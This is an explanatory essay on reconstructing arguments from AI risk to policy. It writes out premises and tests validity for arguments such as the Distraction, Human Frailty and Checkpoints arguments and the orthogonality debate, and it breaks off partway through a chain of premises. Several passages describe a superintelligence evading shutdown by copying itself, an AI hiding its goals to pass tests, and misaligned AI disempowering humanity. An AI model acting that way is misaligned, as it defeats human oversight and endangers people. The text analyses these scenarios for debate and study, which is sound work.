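# Explicit premises and logical validity in arguments from AI risk to policy

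## What an argument from AI risk to policy consists of

An argument from AI risk to policy starts from claims about what AI may do and ends with a recommendation for what someone, usually a government or a company, should do. Legislators, researchers, executives and campaigners make such arguments, some for restricting AI and some against. The recommendation rarely follows from those claims alone. It also depends on how bad the outcome would be, what people ought to do about a danger, and what a given law would achieve. Speakers tend to leave some of these premises out. Logicians deal with such gaps by writing each claim on its own line and checking whether the last line follows from the others.

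A common argument about advanced AI, meaning systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work, has only two lines:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction.
2. Therefore, governments should halt its development.

Line 1 is a premise, a statement that someone offers in support of a conclusion, and line 2 is the conclusion. In "the buses are on strike, so we should walk", the statement before "so" is the premise and the one after it is the conclusion.

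### Why the two-line argument is invalid

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, therefore she owns a Saturn. A reader can see that this argument is valid without knowing whether its premises are true.

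Describing one possible situation in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false shows that the argument is invalid. *Deductions and Validity*, a logic textbook from Valdosta State University, gives the example of inferring that Paris is in France from the premise that Beijing is in China. Both statements are true, but if Paris declared independence from France, the premise would still be true and the conclusion would be false.

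The argument about AI fails the same test. Suppose that advanced AI has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity this century, and that an engineered pandemic has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so unless advanced AI supplies defences that remove the danger. The premise is then true, since "may" covers a one-in-a-million chance. But human extinction would be about ten thousand times more likely under a halt than under continued development, so a government that wants people to survive should not impose a halt. The numbers need not be realistic, because an argument is invalid if its premises could possibly be true while its conclusion is false.

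The argument has another gap. Suppose AI is as dangerous as the most pessimistic forecasters think, but any halt that governments can enforce would drive the work into secret laboratories that take less care. In this case too, the premise is true but a halt would be a mistake.

### The four steps

The repaired argument needs a probability, a comparison of what is at stake, a rule about what to do, and a claim about what the halt would accomplish. The rule is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because facts about a danger do not by themselves establish what anyone should do. Here is the repaired argument in standard form. Standard form lists numbered premises and a conclusion, and marks each derived line with the lines it follows from. The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration.

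1. *Risk claim.* If the development of advanced AI continues, the probability that it causes human extinction this century is at least 10 per cent.
2. *Value claim.* A probability of extinction that high would be worse than the loss of all the benefits of advanced AI.
3. The development of advanced AI, if it continues, will create a danger worse than the loss of all its benefits. (From 1 and 2)
4. *Principle of action.* If an activity will create a danger worse than the loss of all its benefits, and governments can remove the danger by one measure and no other, at a cost no greater than those benefits, then they ought to take that measure.
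5. *Policy claim.* Governments can remove the danger from advanced AI by imposing a worldwide halt and in no other way, and the halt would cost no more than the benefits of advanced AI.
6. Therefore, governments ought to impose a worldwide halt on the development of advanced AI. (From 3, 4 and 5)

The policy claim is that the principle requires a named actor to take a named measure. Line 5 states that the halt falls under the principle, and line 6 states what follows.

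This version is valid. The pandemic story is no longer a counterexample, because one chance in a million contradicts the risk claim. The story of the secret laboratories is no longer one either, because it contradicts the policy claim. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular premise. One opponent of a halt might put the probability at 1 per cent and so reject the risk claim as it stands. Another might accept the 10 per cent but think that strict safety testing would remove the danger just as well, which contradicts "in no other way" in line 5.

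The risk claim is usually the conclusion of a longer argument. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a page that its editors mark as unfinished, sets out eleven such arguments in numbered lines. One is roughly that developers will very likely build some advanced systems that pursue goals, those goals may tend to be bad, and the systems will probably have the power to achieve them against human wishes, so there is some chance that the future goes against humanity's long-run welfare. None of the eleven concludes with a policy. A reader who accepted them all would have a risk claim, though "some chance" is much weaker than 10 per cent, and would still need to supply the other three steps.

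### Valid, sound and persuasive

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so a valid argument can have absurd premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. For example, every square has four sides and a chessboard is a square, so a chessboard has four sides.

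Soundness is harder to establish than it looks. The encyclopedia gives this as one example of a sound argument: all tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, therefore no tigers have scales. But pangolins are mammals and have scales, so the argument, though valid, is unsound. Its conclusion is still true, because tigers have no scales. The pangolin counterexample refutes the argument without showing anything about whether tigers have scales.

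The same holds for arguments about AI. A leading argument for the risk claim is that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful and might take it from humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of this argument, and rightly argues that international concern on this scale should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. If its criticisms succeed, they remove one of the main reasons for believing the risk claim, but showing that the risk is absent would take a separate argument. Similarly, refuting a forecast that regulation will ruin the AI industry does not show that any particular regulation is wise.

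Whether an argument persuades people is a separate question from whether it is valid. "My grandfather smoked all his life and died at ninety-five, so smoking can't be that dangerous" is invalid, but it has comforted many smokers. "The shop is shut, therefore the shop is shut" is valid, but it would convince nobody who doubted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), whether good arguments persuade is largely an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Some experiments suggest that good arguments often change people's minds, while other research finds that they have almost no effect on beliefs people treat as part of their identity, such as political and moral convictions. Much also depends on whether listeners trust the speaker. How people receive an argument about AI is therefore poor evidence of its quality.

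The standard form can accommodate uncertainty by stating a probability inside a premise, as the risk claim above does. The evidence for "at least 10 per cent" may be patchy, as evidence about the future usually is, but the steps from that line onward remain deductive. Validity can therefore be a suitable standard even if people seldom reason deductively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes growing support for the view that everyday reasoning is mostly probabilistic and open to revision, which is surely true of most reasoning about AI. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so a critic with new evidence has to say which line it counts against.

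### Kinds of premise

Different kinds of premises call for different evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. Arguments for a policy also need principles of action. Several examples below come from two guests in that study. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

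| Kind of premise | Example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | How people use the words, and whether both sides mean the same thing by them |
| Present fact | Countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history (LeCun) | Observation, measurement, historical records |
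| Forecast | People will have AI assistants at least as smart as the systems that try to manipulate them (LeCun) | Trends, the frequency of similar events, forecasters' past accuracy, and in the end the passage of time |
| Causal claim | Such an assistant will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail (LeCun) | Experiments, comparison of similar cases, knowledge of the mechanism |
| Evaluation | Human extinction is unacceptable (both men) | Consistency with other judgements of value, and reflection on imagined cases |
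| Principle of action | Nobody may run a large risk with other people's lives without their consent | Consistency with other principles, and whether its results in other cases are acceptable |

Evidence cannot settle every disagreement. Koçak and colleagues suggest that collecting data can resolve disputes about present facts and translating between vocabularies can resolve disputes about definitions, but people who differ over values may have to bargain.

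The study treats some principles of action as evaluations, but one of its own comparisons shows why it helps to separate the two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. The study finds them divided on questions of value, including whether the transition is desirable given its harm to stability, and whether a transition that is beneficial on average justifies policy action. The first question is about how good an outcome is, and the second is about what to do. People can agree on the first kind of question and still disagree on the second. For example, nearly everyone thinks five deaths are worse than one, but many would refuse to kill one person to save five.

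Real arguments mix these kinds of premise. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint as four premises. The first, that highly capable AI is likely this century, is a forecast. The second, that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, combines a claim about the past with a claim about causes. The third, that uncoordinated deployment for profit increases the risk, is a causal claim. The fourth, that prudence demands precaution, is a principle of action. The summary contains no explicit value claim, presumably because most readers already accept that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future) would be bad. It also names no measure. The paper adds duties for researchers, such as transparency and deliberate attempts to break their own systems,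 but a campaigner could add a moratorium instead.

In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76 per cent of conclusions. Speakers left unstated only 5 per cent of their forecasts and 9 per cent of their factual premises, but 42.5 per cent of their evaluations and nearly 40 per cent of their definitions. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the public, but the two-line argument also states a forecast and leaves its value claim unstated.

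### The policies under debate in late 2026

By December 2026 American politicians and campaigners were defending everything from no new regulation to a ban. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wanted mandatory audits and binding safety standards, and told Senate leaders that the most advanced systems pose "plausibly existential risks to humanity". Senator Adam Schiff also invoked an existential threat in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he favoured independent monitors inside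 AI companies. Less than three months later he had a bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, one of three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new regulator is running. Politicians and campaigners thus used much the same risk claim to support audits, monitors, approval before release, a pause and a ban.

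People also argue for the same policy from different claims about risk. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Cappelletti quoted supporters of the ban. One, a Google DeepMind engineer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Another, an OpenAI researcher, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

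President Donald Trump took the opposite side at a summit in November, but reports of the speech differ by one word. Trump granted that AI has "some bad elements" but, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), opposed any form of "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the word as "globalist". A critic would need to know which policy claim to answer, because opposition to robust regulation covers most of the bills before Congress, while opposition to globalist regulation might not cover any of them.

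On either reading, the short form of the argument is that regulation would stifle AI, so governments should not regulate it. This is invalid too. If a rule set the industry back by a year of growth but prevented a disaster many times worse, the premise would be true and governments should still adopt the rule. To make the argument valid, an opponent of regulation has to state how much a given rule would slow development and with what probability, how bad that loss would be compared with the harm the rule might prevent, what principle requires governments to hold back in such a case, and why that principle rules out this measure in particular.

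## Writing the argument out, unstated premises included

People usually argue about AI policy in speeches, columns and interviews, where they mix their premises with anecdotes and leave some out. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Many enthymemes are harmless. The CAUL OER Collective's textbook chapter *Implicit premises* gives the example of a pet mouse called Squeaky, whose owner reasons that its teeth will keep growing for life because all rodents' teeth do. The unstated premise is that mice are rodents, which nobody would dispute. But another of the Collective's chapters, *The Principle of Charity*, warns that speakers sometimes leave a premise out because it is implausible. Writing the argument out in full reveals such premises.

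### A six-step procedure

Suppose that a newspaper columnist writes: "AI models already help amateurs make biological weapons, and the companies that sell them admit they can't prevent it. Congress must act in its next session." Later she praises a bill that would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The University of Idaho's *Core 105*, a set of course notes, divides reconstruction into finding the explicit steps, finding the implicit ones and putting both in standard form. For a policy argument it helps to go more slowly:

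1. *Find the conclusion, and state it with its actor, measure and date.* "Congress must act in its next session" gives an actor and a date but no measure. Her praise for the bill supplies one. If she had praised no bill, the reader should leave the measure blank and not invent one.
2. *List the stated premises*, leaving out anecdotes and repetition.
3. *Split compound premises.* Her first sentence makes three claims: that the models help amateurs, that the companies cannot prevent it, and that they admit this. A critic may accept one and reject another. The admission is only evidence for the second claim, so it can drop out of the main argument.
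4. *Fix the meaning of key words.* "Help" could mean explaining what a virus is or guiding someone through every stage of production. Words for disasters need the same care. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as if they meant the same thing, though a disaster can kill millions of people without ending humanity.
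5. *Add the weakest premise that closes each gap.* A weaker premise claims less, so the author has less to defend.
6. *Check that the author could accept what has been added.* If the columnist has written that the state should never license any technology, the added premises cannot be hers.

The result looks like this:

1. Advanced AI models give amateurs substantial help in making biological weapons.
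2. The companies that sell these models cannot prevent this.
3. *(Added)* Passing a law in the next session that requires government approval before the release of such models would greatly reduce this danger at a reasonable cost.
4. *(Added)* If a kind of product gives amateurs substantial help in making biological weapons, the companies that sell it cannot prevent this, and passing a law at a certain time would greatly reduce the danger at a reasonable cost, then Congress ought to pass that law at that time.
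5. Therefore, Congress ought to pass a law in its next session that requires government approval before the release of advanced AI models. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4)

Without the clause about reducing the danger, line 4 would require Congress to pass even laws that achieved nothing. Adding a condition to a rule makes it weaker and easier to accept, but the argument then needs a premise stating that the condition holds. Here that premise is line 3, which the columnist never mentioned and which may be the hardest to defend.

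### Charity and fidelity

The principle of charity tells readers to put an argument in its most reasonable form before they criticise it. *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, by Jacquette, defends the principle partly as a matter of fairness and partly because people whose arguments are worth studying usually mean to give good ones. Charity may also involve toning down a conclusion. Jacquette's example is an argument from Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*: despising flowers offends God, the offence grows with the flower's beauty, and the tulip is the most beautiful flower, so whoever despises the tulip offends God "beyond measure". The premises support only the claim that despising tulips offends God more than despising any other flower does. A speaker who says that AI "must be stopped" may likewise mean something milder.

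The strongest version of an argument may not be the author's own. A campaigner may believe that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's survival, whatever the odds. A critic who thinks in costs and benefits might try to strengthen her argument by adding a cost-benefit rule and an estimate of the odds. Refuting that estimate would not refute her actual reasoning. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier reports the objection that "steelmanning", or answering the strongest version of an opponent's view, may distort that view, and that it is arrogant to assume one knows best what the best argument for it is.

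How much to improve an argument depends on the purpose. Someone replying to a senator should stay close to what the senator believes. Someone deciding how to vote on a bill wants the best argument for it, whoever thought of it. A writer can give both versions, as long as the reader knows which is which.

Reconstructing an argument faithfully is hard because authors often have no missing premise in mind. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, recalls concluding that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, without noticing that he had skipped a premise. He therefore looks for what the argument needs, whatever the author was thinking. Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, start instead from the beliefs that a reader has grounds to ascribe to the author. If those beliefs don't make the argument valid, and ascribing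 others would be too implausible, the reader should conclude that the author made a mistake rather than add a premise just to make the argument valid.

### The linking conditional

The advice to add the weakest premise contains a trap. For any argument, the weakest premise that closes the gap is a linking conditional, which has the form "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Jacquette's example is the inference from "roses are red" to "violets are blue". It is plainly invalid, but it becomes valid as soon as someone adds "if roses are red, then violets are blue". The two-line argument for a halt is just as easy to repair:

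1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction.
2. *(Added)* If advanced AI may cause human extinction, then governments should halt its development.
3. Therefore, governments should halt its development. (From 1 and 2)

Adding line 2 gives the reader nothing new to assess, because anyone who doubted that the conclusion followed will doubt line 2 for the same reason. Govier would never count a linking conditional as a missing premise, and uses a story by Lewis Carroll to argue against the practice. In the story, a tortoise grants two premises and the conditional that links them to a conclusion, but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further conditional linking all three to it, then another, without end. Jacquette allows the linking conditional as a last resort, mainly when there is evidence that the author had it in mind.

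A general premise is more useful, because people can test it on other cases. Hitchcock finds one by replacing a term that appears in both the premise and the conclusion with "any". Suppose someone argues that Depo-Provera is safe because it is an effective contraceptive. The linking conditional, "if Depo-Provera is an effective contraceptive, it is safe", is hard to test without already knowing whether Depo-Provera is safe. The general premise is "any effective contraceptive is safe", and the Dalkon Shield refutes it, because it was effective but not safe.

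The repeated term in the two-line argument is "advanced AI", so the general premise is that governments should halt the development of any technology that may cause human extinction. Some virus research has a minute chance of causing a pandemic that kills everyone, but it also produces vaccines, and few people would halt all of it. A supporter of halting AI development therefore needs a narrower rule, such as the principle of action in the four-step argument.

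How far to generalise an unstated premise is a matter of judgement. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. He thinks it fair to reply that the same reasoning would have legalised heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal, but unfair to bring up driving without a seat belt, which is no more dangerous than hang-gliding, because the argument compares drugs. Govier worries that general premises commit authors to more than they said. She cites the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued that since it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, the limit could be lowered until it controlled the population. A reader could supply the premise that anything permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. That premise is easy to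 refute, but Hardin may never have believed it.

General premises also have exceptions. In an example from *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010), Tony says that Max can fly because bats can fly, and Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. Bob can still believe that bats can fly, and rejects only the step from bats in general to Max. The paper uses such cases to defend writing the linking conditional on its own line, supported by the general premise. This is useful in policy arguments because an opponent may accept a rule for most dangerous technologies but hold that AI is an exception.

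### The Distraction Argument

Both sides of the debate about existential risk rely on unstated premises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for the tacit assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI. Swoboda and colleagues took the other side's arguments from interviews, editorials and blogs and put three of them in standard form. They aimed to reconstruct a plausible line of thought rather than anyone's exact views, so the critics they quote need not accept every premise.

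The Distraction Argument runs, in brief:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
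3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms. (From 1 and 2)

This is valid, although line 2 is a linking conditional. But the conclusion only describes an effect and recommends nothing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives one recommendation that might follow, namely that present harms such as lost jobs and biased systems "demand immediate governance". People who fear extinction can agree with that. The more contentious recommendation is to stop discussing existential risk, as a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people should not care about both. To reach the contentious conclusion, the sceptic needs something like this:

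4. *(Added)* The harm done by this distraction outweighs whatever the talk does to reduce existential risk.
5. *(Added)* If talk of a danger distracts from addressing real harms, and the harm done by the distraction outweighs whatever the talk does to reduce the danger, then policymakers should set that talk aside.
6. Therefore, policymakers should set aside talk of existential risk from AI. (From 3, 4 and 5)

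Line 4 depends on how large the existential risk is. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent, and thinks that discussion helps to reduce it, will reject the line even if the distraction is real. So the sceptic has to argue about the risk itself.

Swoboda and colleagues find the original premises largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did soar, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing alarm. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, which suggests that politicians had not forgotten present harms, though it does not show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals directly, in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people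 in the United States and Britain. Warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without making them less concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses this result to support a general presumption against claims of distraction.

The sceptic's best reply is that institutions may behave differently from individuals. A legislature has limited hours and a regulator has a limited budget, so one subject can displace another even if no voter becomes less worried about either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but treats it as an open question how they bear on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues themselves concede that there may be some trade-offs. To establish line 3, the sceptic would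 need evidence about committee time and research grants.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics say that the danger comes from people being careless, ignorant or malicious, and that society should deal with those failings instead of worrying about rogue superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues give the argument five premises and intermediate steps before the conclusion:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
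2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way. (From 1 and 2)
4. There are other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.
6. Therefore, there is little need to do so. (From 3, 4 and 5)

Lines 1 to 4 contain no claim about how to divide a budget, so the recommendation depends entirely on line 5, a linking conditional. The general form of line 5 is that if a measure reduces a danger and is worth taking anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to the danger itself. Handwashing is a counterexample, because it reduces the spread of disease and is worth doing anyway, but governments still need to study pandemics.

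Handwashing is not enough to stop a pandemic, so the sceptic needs to claim that measures against human frailty would be enough. Two premises could replace line 5. The first is that these measures would reduce the risk so much that work on takeover scenarios could reduce it little further. The second is that there is little need to devote significant resources to a danger when further work on it could achieve little. With these premises the argument is valid, and critics can see which premises to dispute.

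Swoboda and colleagues dispute the sufficiency claim. Finding out which human failings matter most may require research on takeover scenarios, and people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They also doubt line 1, because researchers who each act sensibly might together produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a failure of coordination and therefore a kind of frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, line 1 is true by definition and doesn't help in deciding what to do.

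The sceptic would do better to defend a weaker conclusion, that the next million dollars might do more good if spent on secure laboratories, honest testing and competent regulators than on a study of superintelligence. Those measures would help against misuse and accidents as well as a takeover. Because this conclusion is only about where extra money should go, it is compatible with spending a good deal on both. The sceptic would still have to support it with estimates of what each kind of spending achieves.

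### The Checkpoints Argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Others point out that even a superintelligence would need electricity, chips and access to weapons, all of which people could withhold. Swoboda and colleagues combine these thoughts:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several checkpoints.
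2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, the grant of access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint that humans encounter, they have the opportunity to intervene to "prevent or mitigate" the risk.
4. Therefore, humans have the ability to prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by deciding well at these points. (From 1, 2 and 3)

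The conclusion omits the words "or mitigate", which appear in the premises. If the best decision at each checkpoint would cut the probability of catastrophe by only a tenth, people could mitigate the risk but not avoid it, so the premises would be true and the conclusion false. The premises also leave open whether people would recognise a checkpoint when they reached it.

Two more premises would make the sceptic's argument valid. The first is that humans can recognise at least one checkpoint while the AI is still too weak to resist them. The second is that if they can do so, enough of them can cooperate to stop the threat there. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, noting that new abilities in AI models have been hard to predict and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. They have even less confidence in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence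 might earn money, break into computer systems and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

A sceptic could reply that humanity needs only one safeguard to work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe several ways humanity might survive: AI systems may never become extremely powerful, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. An objection to one of these need not apply to the others. The sceptic could then conclude that humanity will probably survive, a weaker claim than that humanity can prevent every threat, but one more relevant to policy. The safeguards could still fail together. An AI that can hide its goals might pass its tests before release and also avoid being shut down afterwards.

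Even the original conclusion would not show that governments can relax, because people who are able to prevent a disaster may still fail to do so. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the call for a pause can itself be read as applying the Checkpoints Argument, and Pinker's advice, taken literally, is what supporters of a ban on superintelligence want.

### Common errors

A straw man is a version of an argument that is easier to refute than the one its author gave. It would be a straw man to say that critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru infer from AI's present harms that it could never threaten humanity, because the Distraction Argument makes no such inference. It would also be a straw man to say that everyone who wants a pause believes extinction is certain. Checking each added premise against the author's other statements catches many of these mistakes.

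Another error is to add a premise so strong that nobody holds it. *The Case of the Missing Premise* gives the example of someone who infers a suspect's guilt from a confession. A mechanical generalisation of this inference is "Anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty", which false confessions refute. The speaker probably meant that confessions are usually reliable, or that this one was. Similarly, a critic might attribute to supporters of AI regulation the premise that governments should ban anything that could kill someone, which would require banning ladders.

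A premise can also be so vague that nobody can deny it. Supporters and opponents of a ban can both accept that "governments should respond appropriately to serious risks" and still disagree about which response is appropriate. Adding this premise therefore does not make the ban follow from the danger. One test is to ask what somebody who rejected the premise would believe. If no sensible person could believe it, the premise needs more exact terms, such as a probability, a cost or a named measure.

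## Testing whether the conclusion about risk follows

A reader who has written an argument out in full can check whether its conclusion follows. They should check the argument for the risk claim separately, before considering values or policies, because any gap in it is also a gap in the argument for any policy that relies on that claim.

### The counterexample test

As with the two-line argument for a halt, the reader can look for a counterexample, a possible situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. The situation must not contradict itself, and each word must keep the same meaning throughout. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that the argument is valid, since the reader may have missed one. To prove validity, the reader has to show that no counterexample is possible, usually from the argument's form.

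A conclusion about risk can be true even if the harm never happens. Someone who survives a game of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has still run a one-in-six risk of dying. Similarly, a story in which advanced AI arrives and humanity flourishes is a counterexample to the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity, but not to the conclusion that it has at least a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A counterexample to the weaker conclusion has to describe a world in which the premises are true and the chance is below 10 per cent, for instance because engineers there can reliably tell which systems are dangerous before they switch them on.

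### One word with two meanings

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses, so that its premises seem to connect but do not. An example is the argument that feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but the conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find the same fault in what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI:

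1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. (From 1 and 2)

Line 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

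According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" in line 1 means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities, which a superintelligence would have at a much higher level. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. They accept each line in its own sense, but think the conclusion about risk does not follow from the two lines when the senses differ.

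Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If the word means general intelligence, they doubt line 2. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and change them, so a mind that far surpasses people in virtually every field should be able to do so too. If the word means instrumental intelligence, they doubt line 1. Programs already play Go better than any person, but they pose no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could realise all this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

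One of the two authors posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* A commenter pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it *could* escape control. The authors replied that they had meant it definitely would, but that the argument might not need so strong a claim. Another commenter argued that a highly intelligent agent can keep a narrow goal, and offered as proof AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an agent that would be superintelligent but needs too much computation to build. The authors answered that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all. This answer does not help them much, because the danger described in the standard argument is a machine that outwits people without ever questioning its goals.

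Someone else on the forum suggested that a critic of an argument usually has in mind a possible world where the premises are true and the conclusion false, and asked the authors what theirs looked like. They did not describe one, but one can be built from their paper. It contains two kinds of machine. Machines with general intelligence escape human control, but they always reflect on their goals and settle on ones that leave people unharmed. Machines with only instrumental intelligence can have any goal, including harmful ones, but never think about anything except board games. Line 1 is true of the first kind and line 2 of the second, yet nobody is in danger. If the argument uses "intelligence" in these two senses, it is therefore invalid.

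The authors also gave a more formal version in the discussion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk to humanity.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore, AI poses an existential risk to humanity. (From 1 and 2)

This argument has the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", called modus ponens, which is valid whatever A and B stand for. The authors first charged that the argument was invalid, but they now question whether line 2 is true, because they doubt that a single machine could be clever enough to escape control and still have any goal whatever.

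Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises of the original argument. If a paperclip-making AI considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it has not yet changed its mind, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. By that standard it should nearly always keep its current goal. An AI can therefore be fully capable of reflecting on its goals and still not revise them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to act on them.

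Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Dung replies that people don't revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen. The comparison is imperfect, since hunger strikers act against the drive for food, though they presumably still feel it. The way engineers train many AI systems supports Dung better. They choose a reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system can become extremely good at earning it, however pointless it is. Dung says it is an open question whether the same holds for a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

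Häggström admits that his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, morality might not favour human survival, since a world full of blissful machines might contain more pleasure than a world of people. Dung adds that philosophers who think moral judgements necessarily motivate are making a point about what counts as a moral judgement. Their view does not rule out an AI that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, because they would say that it had not judged sincerely.

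Müller and Cannon's charge therefore succeeds only against people who use "intelligence" to mean all-round brilliance when explaining how AI escapes control, and mere skill at finding means to an end when explaining how it could have terrible goals. But the original argument has another gap even if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout. Line 2 is only the claim that any goals are possible. Suppose that superintelligence is coming, will escape control and could have any goals, but that the only practical way of building it almost always produces goals that are harmless to people. Both premises are then true, but the danger may be tiny. Häggström could reply that this is still a risk, because he counts any probability above zero as one. On that reading the conclusion more or less follows, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance would make it true. He puts the risk over the next hundred years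 at around 10 per cent, and an argument for a figure like that needs a premise about how likely harmful goals are.

### A valid chain of conditionals

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument for critics to answer. Leonard Dung had published a longer argument in 2024 partly to give critics a clear target. It concludes that AI will disempower humanity, meaning that humanity will permanently lose the ability to decide its own future, through extinction or in some other way. Slightly shortened, it runs:

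1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, it will build such AI by 2100.
3. If humanity builds such AI by 2100, some of that AI will be misaligned.
4. If some of that AI is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If some of the misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity, AI will have disempowered humanity by 2100.
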